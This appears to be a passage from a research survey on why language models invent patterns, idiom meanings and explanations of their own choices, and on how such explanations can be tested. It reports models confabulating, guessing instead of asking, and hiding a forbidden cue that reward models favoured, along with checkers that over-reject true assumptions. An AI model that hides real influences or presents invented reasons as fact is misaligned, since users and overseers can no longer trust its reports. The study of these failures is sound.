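| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |

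Mai and colleagues conclude that most models are more prone to illusory patterns than people are. The ratios were equal, so they think a neutral participant should choose each option half the time.

But the same ratio of good to bad statements is stronger evidence when it comes from a longer record. Suppose an investor starts by treating every possible share of good news as equally likely. After g good and b bad statements, she should expect a share of (g + 1)/(g + b + 2). This is 17/26, or 65.4%, for the larger company and 9/14, or 64.3%, for the smaller one. The larger company's estimate is slightly higher, and its longer record makes that estimate more certain. A cautious investor could reasonably prefer it for either reason.

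A slight perceived difference can also produce the same choice every time. GPT-3.5 chose the smaller company in only 6% of its answers, which shows a consistent preference but is weak evidence of how large a difference the model perceived. Participants could not answer that the options were equally good, much as "random" had seemed unavailable for the number series. The investment prompt told them that they must answer, and Mai and colleagues excluded responses without a clear choice.

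Mai and colleagues' best reply is a control in which the larger group had the worse ratio. In the animal task, it had 16 good statements to 8 bad, against 9 to 4 for the smaller group. They ran four models on this version of both tasks, and in seven of the eight cases the models still chose the smaller option significantly less than half the time. By the formula above, the smaller animal group now scores higher, 66.7% to 65.4%. But that depends on the starting assumption. Someone with a firmer expectation of equal good and bad, worth five imaginary statements of each kind, would still rate the larger group higher, 61.8% to 60.9%.

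The models' explanations show invention more clearly than their choices do. Llama and Gemma often described one group of animals as cooperative and the other as individualistic, although both groups had the same mix of good and bad behaviour. A preference for the longer record could explain the choices, but not the claimed difference in character.

The neutral point in the rating task is also debatable. Many economists would suspect price-fixing if three competitors met and then all raised their prices, so a rating of 5 or 6 seems defensible. The four models tested in a further control did respond to evidence. Their average ratings fell to between 2.55 and 2.67 when the promotion decision came before the emails and the pricing decisions came before the visits, and rose above 6.6 when there was direct evidence of a connection. Most models still rated the ambiguous versions much higher than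 people did, though people's ratings aren't necessarily right.

Mai and colleagues tried two remedies on three open models. One was a reminder in the prompt to compare proportions and ignore the total number of statements for the choices, and to give alternative explanations and acknowledge uncertainty for the ratings.

The other remedy changed the model's internal activity directly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, to find the ten features that the reminder changed most. Then, without using the reminder, they pushed the model's activity in the direction the reminder had moved those features while it wrote its answer.

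| Model | Smaller animal group: original | Reminder | Internal change | Connection rating: original | Reminder | Internal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17% | 25% | 35% | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 28% | 50% | 57% | 4.14 | 3.44 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 24% | 32% | 5.12 | 3.80 | 4.04 |

In the investment task, both remedies left all three models within about ten percentage points of an even split. The reminder's effect on the choices mainly shows that models can partly obey an instruction to disregard the amount of evidence, but it can't show that doing so was correct.

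The internal change was less specific than it appears in the table. When Mai and colleagues instead pushed ten randomly selected features in Llama, its choice of the smaller animal group rose from 17% to 29%, two-thirds of the increase produced by the targeted features. Its connection rating fell to 5.31, a little under half of the drop produced by the targeted features. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect.

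### Meanings for sayings that nobody says

In April 2025, people discovered that Google would explain a proverb they had just made up if they searched for it followed by the word "meaning". The explanations appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. In the best-known example, which appears in Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, Google's summary interpreted "You can't lick a badger twice" to mean that you can't trick the same person twice.

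The software developer Simon Willison entered the phrase "A swan won't prevent a hurricane". The summary he got back said the phrase meant that a small, harmless creature can't stop an overwhelming event, and that it was a reminder to accept what we can't control. The summary came with two unrelated links, one of them about "black swan" events and Hurricane Milton.

This is quite a good reading of the words, and a person who had to guess would probably have given a similar answer. According to Engadget, the mistake was assuming that the phrase was an established one. The linguist Arnold Zwicky quotes a *Wired* article that similarly calls the answers wrong at least in suggesting that these are common phrases.

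A claim about a phrase's origin is harder to defend than one about its meaning, because nobody can work out a history from the words alone. Google's summary gave "never throw a poodle at a pig" a biblical origin. *Hallucinated proverbs* (Zwicky, 2025) reports that a reader asked about the origin of "You can't get a song out of Mitzi" and was told that it probably came from the meaning of the name Mitzi. When the reader asked again, the summary described the phrase as a common idiom with no specific origin.

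Offering a likely meaning is reasonable if the answer labels it as a guess. For example, "I can't find this as an established saying, but it would probably mean that you can't fool someone twice" gives a useful interpretation without claiming that the saying exists. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw* (2025) pointed out that Google had the information it needed to answer this way, since the same results page showed that nothing matched the exact phrase.

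Google told Android Authority that it had instead limited AI Overviews for such "false premise" searches because they run into data voids, topics on which the web has little relevant material. This prevents the false claim, but it also withholds the guess from someone who wants help with an unfamiliar phrase in a novel.

A model that confidently answered "no such saying exists" would sometimes be wrong. Zwicky recounts how a character in the comic strip *Zits* made up the expression "had the radish" to see whether it would catch on. The proverb scholar Wolfgang Mieder then recognised it as a phrase that some people in Vermont already used for something that is done for. A model that searched and found nothing could truthfully report that, but it couldn't conclude that nobody uses the phrase.

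Models are also inconsistent when a user asks outright whether a saying is real. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on 200 fabricated Persian idioms and proverbs, asking once whether each was real and once whether it was fake. Averaged over both questions, GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fabrications as genuine and Gemma 3 27B accepted 83.25%. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% with one wording and 3.5% with the other. The paper's main text and appendix label the two questions in opposite ways, so it is unclear which wording produced the higher rate.

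A general bias towards "yes" or "no" would produce such a swing without any knowledge of Persian idioms. This part of the test contained no genuine idioms, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares ways of making models check the assumptions in a question before answering, and tests them on true assumptions as well as false ones. The methods that caught the most false assumptions also tended to reject the most true ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false assumptions in a set of cancer questions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to checkers that reject whatever they can't verify.

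They also examined 100 real questions to chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13%. If V_F is a method's average score on questions with a false presupposition and V_T its score on the rest, its expected score is

0.13 V_F + 0.87 V_T.

Answering directly, without a special check, worked best by this measure. The measure counts rejecting a truth as equal to accepting a falsehood, which may be wrong for medicine, where a false assumption can lead to a harmful decision. Wang and colleagues add that false assumptions may be more common in medicine because patients know less about the subject.

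Allowing models to answer "random" did not have this drawback on the orderly number series, probably because the rules for those series are easy to check. A model can test a rule for five numbers with simple arithmetic on the prompt, but a question about cancer rarely contains the evidence needed to check its assumptions.

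## Why models fill a gap instead of asking or declining

Instead of inventing what an underspecified request leaves out, a model can ask the user for it, or state an assumption and answer on that basis. In the tests below, models usually did neither.

### What research agents do with a vague question

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted these responses in deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report. To learn what people tend to leave out, they studied two weeks of questions that three junior researchers had sent to such an agent. When an answer missed the point, the junior researchers reworded the question. The details they added were mostly limits on scope (such as a place or period), exact technical terms, or preferences about the answer.

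Wen and colleagues then removed such details from three existing sets of research questions, producing 1,922 underspecified versions. A language model sorted the agents' responses, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 192. The table gives percentages for the versions with every such detail removed.

| Agent | Question set | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing the gap |
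|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
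| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often than the other agents, but mainly when the question was missing a lot of information. When only the scope was missing, no agent asked in more than 2% of cases. The labels are based on what the agents wrote, so an agent may have detected a gap without mentioning it.

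One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a treatment after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question was about the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap worms. With only "a fungus" in the question, DR Tulu wrote that it would cover two related systems, one involving mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

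Stating an assumption didn't guarantee a good answer. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when a question is very unclear, and such questions would get worse answers anyway. To test whether stating an assumption itself lowers quality, a researcher would have to make an agent answer the same question with and without a stated assumption. Stating an assumption also lets readers see it and reject it, a benefit the scores don't measure.

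Checking a report's references doesn't reveal whether it answered the question the user meant. When questions were complete, 70.9% of the documents GPT-5.4 cited supported its claims, compared with 68.8% for the vaguest questions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The agents' search terms offer some evidence of where the missing details came from. When questions were vaguer, more of the search words had not appeared in the question, earlier searches or the documents found so far. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents relied more on what they had learned in training. But part of the increase occurs simply because a vague question contains fewer specific words to reuse.

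Searching the web helps a model less than having the detail the user left out. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions about pictures from Korean websites and rewrote each one to spell out what the user had left implicit. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions, 55.6% when it could search the web, and 57.6% on the rewritten questions without searching. Some of the gain from rewriting came from describing the picture in words, so the model didn't have to interpret it.

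A model may recognise that information is missing but misjudge how much. When Huang and colleagues asked models how many facts were missing from logic problems that lacked two, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the true number barely improved their choice of questions, and they often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer.

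### How one reading can hide the others

Some software researchers detect vague requests by having a model write several programs for the same task and running them on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, the task probably has more than one reading. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested how often this works. They used 378 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, in versions altered to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had three models write ten programs for each.

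All ten programs behaved identically on every test for 50.3% to 73.0% of the altered exercises, depending on the model and the type of alteration. With 25 programs, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%. Sometimes the shared reading was the intended one, but all ten programs were wrong in the same way on 23% to 55% of the altered exercises, compared with 10% to 11% of the originals.

Even an original exercise could be underspecified. In one, the task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the correct answer in the tests was the largest whole number.

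Suppose a model has a 97% chance of following one reading of a task and a 3% chance of following any other. If ε is the chance of another reading, the chance that n programs all follow the main one is

(1 − ε)^n.

For ten programs this is 0.97^10, or about 74%, and for 25 programs it is 47%. Ten matching programs rule out other readings with 95% confidence only if those readings have a combined chance above 26%. Lowering that threshold to 1% would take about 300 programs per exercise, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the whole collection with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

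A single program shows even less about whether the model could have read the request another way. Once an early line compares numbers, the later lines follow from it, so the finished program looks the same whether another reading had a 3% chance or none.

If the user then asks why the program ignores text, the model may well reply that the task required a number. This is a prediction, since Richter and Papadakis didn't ask for explanations. The transcript would contain a clear program and no hint of an alternative, so an explanation that treats the model's interpretation of the request as obvious would fit the transcript well.

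A model also doesn't ask for clarification when it generates only one reading of a request. Richter and Papadakis simulated an assistant, based on GPT-4.1-mini, that asked the user for clarification only when the programs it generated disagreed. On 23% to 50% of the altered MBPP exercises, its programs agreed on a wrong reading, so it returned a wrong program without asking. When it did ask, its questions were about the differences between its programs, so they could miss a more basic mistake that all the programs shared. On the ambiguous exercises, clarification raised its success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it achieved on the original exercises.

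### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Models also guess when they are unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do so because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". Such grading gives no credit for a request for clarification either.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which three chatbots were asked, without any context, what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the letters.

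The argument takes only a little algebra. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L.

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means

p > L / (1 + L).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right scores better than declining. With a penalty of 1, a guess needs more than a 50% chance of being right to score better than declining. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

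In the animal game, if the only clue is that the animal can swim, there are four candidates. If they are equally likely, a guess has an expected score of 0.25 when wrong answers carry no penalty and −0.5 when each one loses a point. Asking whether the animal has gills would be more useful than guessing or giving up. But if the test marks only the model's first reply, the question scores 0, so guessing scores better on average when there is no penalty.

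Guesses are often right more than one time in four. Huang and colleagues point out that on one medical test, a mid-sized model got roughly 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete information it started with. At that accuracy, guessing scores better on average than declining to answer, even if a wrong answer loses one point.

A very small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. According to OpenAI figures in MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI’s New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations*, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions in a factual test correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. Without a penalty, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher. With a penalty of L per wrong answer, the scores are 0.22 − 0.26L for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 0.24 − 0.75L for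 o4-mini, so GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher when L exceeds 0.02/0.49, or about 0.04.

Users may dislike a model that often declines to answer. InfoQ (2025) quotes a reader who objected, "Nobody would use something that did that". If the reader is right, companies have a commercial reason to favour guessing, and better tests would not remove that reason.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four declined more often as the stated penalty rose. So the models could take some account of their uncertainty when the prompt gave them a reason to, much as models called more series random once a prompt allowed that answer. But they still answered too often, and at penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by declining every question.

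Benchmark scores affect a model only if its developers train or select models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this, but don't measure how much guessing it causes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding correct answers during training without penalising guesses often makes a model's confidence less accurate and increases its wrong answers in other subjects. They had the model state its confidence, q, and subtracted (q − c)² from its reward, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

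*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) builds the penalty for errors into the training reward. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. By the formula above, a penalty of 100 means the model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure.

### Whether training also rewards invented reasons

The evidence for the incentive argument concerns facts, and applying the argument to explanations is an inference. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading can reward a lucky guess about a birthday, but not one about why a model preferred *The Salt Road*, because there is no answer key for that.

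If training encourages invented reasons, preference training is a more likely cause. People compare responses, and developers use their choices to build a reward model, which scores new responses during training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people give lower ratings to responses that admit uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly states that reward models score confident, fluent answers higher because people prefer them. Both papers draw on earlier research about answers in general, so they don't show how people rate a model's explanations of its own choices.

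*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) studied prompts with a cue that could help the model answer but that it was not supposed to use. The reward model received only the written response, so it couldn't check whether the cue had affected the answer. On average, it gave higher scores to responses that did not acknowledge using the cue. Training on those scores would make a model more likely to leave out a real influence and give a more acceptable reason.

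This is direct evidence that a reward can favour an unfaithful explanation, but the reason may be narrow. A response that mentions using the cue also reveals that the model did something it shouldn't have, and the reward model may have penalised that. The result doesn't show whether reward models score a confident reason higher than an honest statement that there was none. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the wider problem as "faithfulness bias", in which reward models favour plausible explanations because they have no access to the computation behind them. One remedy is to give the reward model information about which parts of the input influenced the answer.

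A more direct test would use near-ties like the novelist's two titles. Raters could choose between "I picked B because it is more memorable" and "Both titles suit the book, and I could easily have picked A". Researchers could then train one copy of a model on those ratings and another on ratings that favour the second reply, and count how often each invents a reason.

### Training a model to ask

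In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask questions before it wrote instructions for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 of the details in each, and turned the rest into a short request. Another model had the full description and played the user, answering only what Qwen3-8B asked. Qwen3-8B's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final instructions.

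When the assistant had to ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after. The training therefore improved its questions but had little effect on its guesses.

One drawback is the extra questions. If the assistant could choose when to stop asking, the trained model asked many more questions than the original, which rarely asked any. But the trained model still stopped too early and recovered fewer details than when it had to use all its questions.

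Pranav M R and colleagues also tested the assistants with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a photograph they could see while the assistant kept asking questions until they chose to stop. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the original. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, and the average exchange was 267 words, compared with 195 for the original. Each picture still took less time with the trained assistant, at 440 seconds compared with 534.

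The trained assistant's pictures were closer to the photographs on a computed measure of similarity, but the researchers didn't establish that people were more satisfied with them. The assistant never chose when to stop asking, so the test with people measured how well it asked questions, not whether it could tell when one was worth asking.

### When an assumption is good enough

Someone who asks for a poem about elephants may not know what it should contain, unlike someone copying a photograph. Pranav M R and colleagues value a question by how much its answer is likely to improve the result. By that standard, many questions about the poem have very little value.

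The scoring rule above can be extended to show when to ask. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a satisfactory result from p to r, and takes up time and patience worth c points. Asking is better than answering at once when

(r − p)(1 + L) > c.

Suppose asking a question would raise the chance of success from 90% to 99% but deduct 0.1 points. For the poem, a disappointing draft does almost no harm, so the penalty L is about 0. The question then adds only 0.09 points, less than the deduction, so the model should start writing. For a medicine dose with a penalty of 9, the same question adds 0.9 points, so the model should ask.

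A quick draft can also clarify a request, as a question would. A user who sees gentle elephants can immediately say that they should be fierce. Correcting a research report takes more work, because the agents in Wen and colleagues' study could make up to 15 searches and page visits per question, and a user may notice the misunderstanding only after reading a long report.

When a model goes ahead without asking, it helps to state the assumption before starting the work. "I'll assume this is for young children" can shape a poem if the model writes it first, but if the model adds it afterwards, it may have been invented to fit the poem.

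### Conditions that raise invention, ranked by evidence

The best evidence of what makes models invent explanations comes from controlled comparisons, in which researchers change one condition and keep the rest the same. The table lists the evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Condition | Kind of evidence | Source | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored choice for the model to report | Controlled comparison | Shkolnikov | Two models and one list of options |
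| A prompt that implies a rule and doesn't allow "random" as an answer | Controlled comparison | Ishikawa and colleagues | Short number series only |
| Details missing from the request | Controlled comparison | Richter and Papadakis | Measured wrong readings, not explanations |
| No stated penalty for errors | Controlled comparison | Kalai and colleagues | Factual questions only |
| Training that doesn't penalise guesses | Controlled comparison | Damani and colleagues | Wrong answers, not explanations |
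| Earlier reasoning missing from the transcript | Controlled comparison with mixed results | Wu | Clear rise in only four of fifteen models |
| A weak preference between the options | Correlation | Wu | Human labels stood in for the strength of the preference |
| Preference training that rewards confident reasons | Conjecture | *Truthful or Fabricated?* | Evidence concerns hidden cues, not choices made without a reason |

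The top two conditions rank highest because the researchers could directly check what the model invented, either a choice that didn't exist or a rule that didn't fit. The studies of the next three are equally well designed, but the researchers measured something related instead. For instance, a program that follows the wrong reading isn't an explanation, though it gives the model something to explain. Richter and Papadakis also found that on harder, competition-style programming problems, models agreed on wrong programs about as often with the original wording as with details missing.

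The effect of a weak preference would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could measure the probabilities a model assigns to two options, alter one option until the probabilities are nearly equal, and check whether the model then accepts false statements about its choice more often.

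## Testing an explanation by repeating and changing the request

Someone who doubts a model's explanation can often test it without looking inside the model. They can ask for the explanation again from the same starting point, or change the request and see whether the output changes. They can also compare the explanation with something they already know, such as a rule they planted or a log of what the model did.

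### Asking the same question a hundred times

The branching test asks about the model's choice many times, each time from the same saved point in the conversation. Suppose that 100 branches of the secret-number game give 7 in 40 branches, 3 and 4 in 20 each, and 5 and 8 in 10 each. Entropy expresses this spread as a single number. If p_i is the share of branches that gave answer i, the entropy in bits is

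H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

For these 100 branches it is

H = 0.4 × 1.32 + 2 × (0.2 × 2.32) + 2 × (0.1 × 3.32) = 2.12 bits.

H would be 0 if every branch gave the same number, and log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if all ten numbers were equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common answers that would produce the same H, here about 4.4.

A control shows how well the model reports a number it has been given. The tester adds "Your secret number is 7" to the instructions and runs the same branches. If 99 of them give 7 and one gives 3, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and the 2.12 bits in the original game are good evidence that the conversation had not fixed a number. If the control answers are also scattered, the model is bad at this kind of report, and the test can't show whether the original conversation had fixed a number.

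Both runs need the same temperature, because temperature alone changes the spread of answers. A model that gives "7" a score of 2 and "3" a score of 1 has an entropy of 0.53 bits at temperature 0.5, 0.84 at 1 and 0.96 at 2. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small Qwen model gave D a probability above 99.9% on a multiple-choice question, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. At that probability, D would come up nearly every time, so the probability and the samples probably come from different settings.

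A small number of branches tends to understate the spread. With the shares above, five branches would include neither 5 nor 8 about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that the usual estimate of entropy tends to be too low. It also finds that estimating how many different answers a model can give, regardless of how common each one is, detects wrong answers better than many more complicated measures.

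Low entropy is harder to interpret than high entropy. A host with no secret can still answer consistently throughout a game, and a model that tends to pick one number can name it in every branch. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) found stable answers that no stored choice could have produced. They gave OpenAI models number series that fitted more than one rule from a list in the prompt. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3, but with a second 15 under another rule on the list.

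Researchers gave models an ambiguous number sequence and asked for the next number in one session and the rule in another, at temperature 0. GPT-4's rule and next number agreed 82% of the time, compared with about 15% if it had picked among valid answers at random. For the older text-davinci-003, the figures were 67% and 8.5%. The sessions shared no memory, so the agreement must have come from tendencies already in the model. Telling the models to choose randomly between the possible rules made little difference. Yet text-davinci-003 usually ranked the other valid continuations above every invalid one, so it had not ruled them out.

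### Semantic entropy and what followed it

Answers written as sentences are harder to count than numbers because they can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to a factual question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They then calculated the entropy over the clusters.

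Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. A confabulated explanation, by contrast, can be the same every time and can even be true.

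In tests on 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. For entropy that ignores meaning, the figure was 69%. A version of the semantic entropy method that needs only the text of the answers worked about as well, so it can be used on a chatbot whose probabilities are hidden.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a second biography of the same person may cover different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each biography into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim. This could also work for a long account of how a model wrote a poem, with questions like "Did you change the rhyme scheme?"

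The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that the method ranked a wrong answer above a right one only 58% of the time, not much better than chance. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all the samples agreed.

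The clustering can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method counted these as two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Longer answers make this problem worse. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between average length and the number of clusters in answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Once every answer has its own cluster, the text-only version of the method gives the same value for every question.

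Several later methods therefore measure how similar two answers are instead of sorting answers into clusters. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes two of these, kernel language entropy and a measure based on each answer's nearest neighbours. It also describes semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state after a single pass, without repeated sampling. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) looks at which answers imply others, since "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" can both be right.

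Semantic entropy is still in use. In November 2026, the software library *probly* (2026) offered it alongside input clarification, which separates uncertainty caused by an unclear question from the model's own uncertainty. If half the answers to "What is the capital of Georgia?" are Tbilisi and half are Atlanta, the entropy is 1 bit. If specifying the country or the state makes the answers unanimous, the unclear question caused all of that uncertainty.

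Variation across repeated answers is a weaker test of a model's reasons than of its factual claims. Asked repeatedly why it chose *The Salt Road*, a model might praise the title's concreteness in one answer and its hint of a journey in another. Both could have raised the title's probability, so the high entropy would not make either reason false. If the model always credits "clarity", the entropy is zero, but that could happen even if clarity never affected its choices. To find out whether a reason mattered, we have to change the feature it cites and see whether the choice changes.

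### Changing the factor the model cites

A counterfactual test needs an output, an explanation that cites a specific factor, and a request that the tester can edit. The tester changes the cited factor and reruns the request in a new conversation, then restores the original and changes a factor the model did not cite. The measure is

D = P(output changes | cited factor changed) − P(output changes | uncited factor changed).

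Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects 50 people and gives the lack of a certificate as the reason each time. When the tester adds the certificate to all 50 applications, the model accepts 31. When the tester instead changes the hobby each applicant lists, it accepts 6. The difference between the two acceptance rates, D, is 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.16. Rerunning the original applications shows how many the model accepts by chance. If it accepts 5 of the unchanged applications, changing the hobby made almost no difference.

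A high D shows that the certificate affects these decisions, but the model might mention certificates whenever it rejects anyone. We also need cases where the certificate made no difference, to see whether the model cites it less often in those cases.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, tested explanations from 62 models in eight families by changing the question. Half were pretrained models, which only continue text, and half were versions of those models trained to follow instructions. The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, kept only the 5% of edits that read most naturally, and recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word.

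An older test counted only how often explanations mentioned words that had changed the answer. A model can get a perfect score on it by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose that out of 1,000 inserted words, 100 change the answer. The explanations mention 60 of those 100, and 300 of the other 900. The correlation, known as phi, is

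φ = (60 × 600 − 40 × 300) / √(100 × 900 × 360 × 640) = 24,000 / 144,000 = 0.17.

The old test would score this model at 60%, without taking account of the 300 mentions of words that made no difference.

Larger models generally had higher correlations. Instruction training, by contrast, had no clear effect on faithfulness. On two of the three sets of questions, instruction-trained models mentioned more of the words that mattered, but they also mentioned more of the words that didn't, mostly because their explanations were longer.

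Siegel and colleagues also offer a less favorable interpretation of the trend with size. If a problem has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, and a model that has learned to give plausible explanations will describe it. The explanation will then be correct even if the model has no access to how it reached the answer. They suggest testing this on ambiguous tasks with several plausible routes to an answer, using edits that affect only some of the routes. An underspecified request allows this kind of test, because the model can't work out from general knowledge which route it took.

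Searching explanations for a word misses synonyms and counts "this detail is irrelevant" as a mention. Changing one detail of the request also misses a reason when another reason is enough to produce the same answer. For example, an applicant who lacks both a certificate and experience may still be rejected after gaining the certificate, even though lacking it would have been enough to reject her.

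Edits can change more than the tester intends. Adding a certificate to an application also makes it longer and may make the applicant seem more ambitious. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer records and got records with medically inconsistent details. They avoided this by comparing real records that differed in one or two details. When two details differ, however, the comparison can't show which one changed the answer.

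A tester can also have the model choose the edit. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, give the example of a model that rejects a CV for a software job. When asked for a small edit that would reverse its decision, the model changes a biology degree to one in computer science. The tester then submits the new CV in a fresh conversation, since the model might otherwise accept it only because of the earlier request. In their experiments, success depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Llama 2 70B could reliably make such edits for film reviews but not for the other tasks. A failure is less informative than a success, because a different wording of the request might have worked.

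### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

A good explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case, a property called counterfactual simulatability. The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who found that these explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in such predictions.

The benefit ranged by task from 43% of the possible improvement for diabetes diagnoses to 6% for dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The dilemmas often have no agreed answer, so they are the closest of the tasks to an underspecified request. Explanations of predicted incomes were most misleading when the person's education or occupation changed, but changing sex, race or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant details, and were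 not hiding social bias.

Models' own explanations had a small advantage over those borrowed from other models, even in the Gemma 3 family, which does not reason before answering. In that family, the advantage can't have come from hidden reasoning that the other models never saw.

The predictors in all these comparisons were other models, but Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants read a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

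That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain that could easily be due to chance. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, the gain is 5% of the possible improvement. The models and questions differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time.

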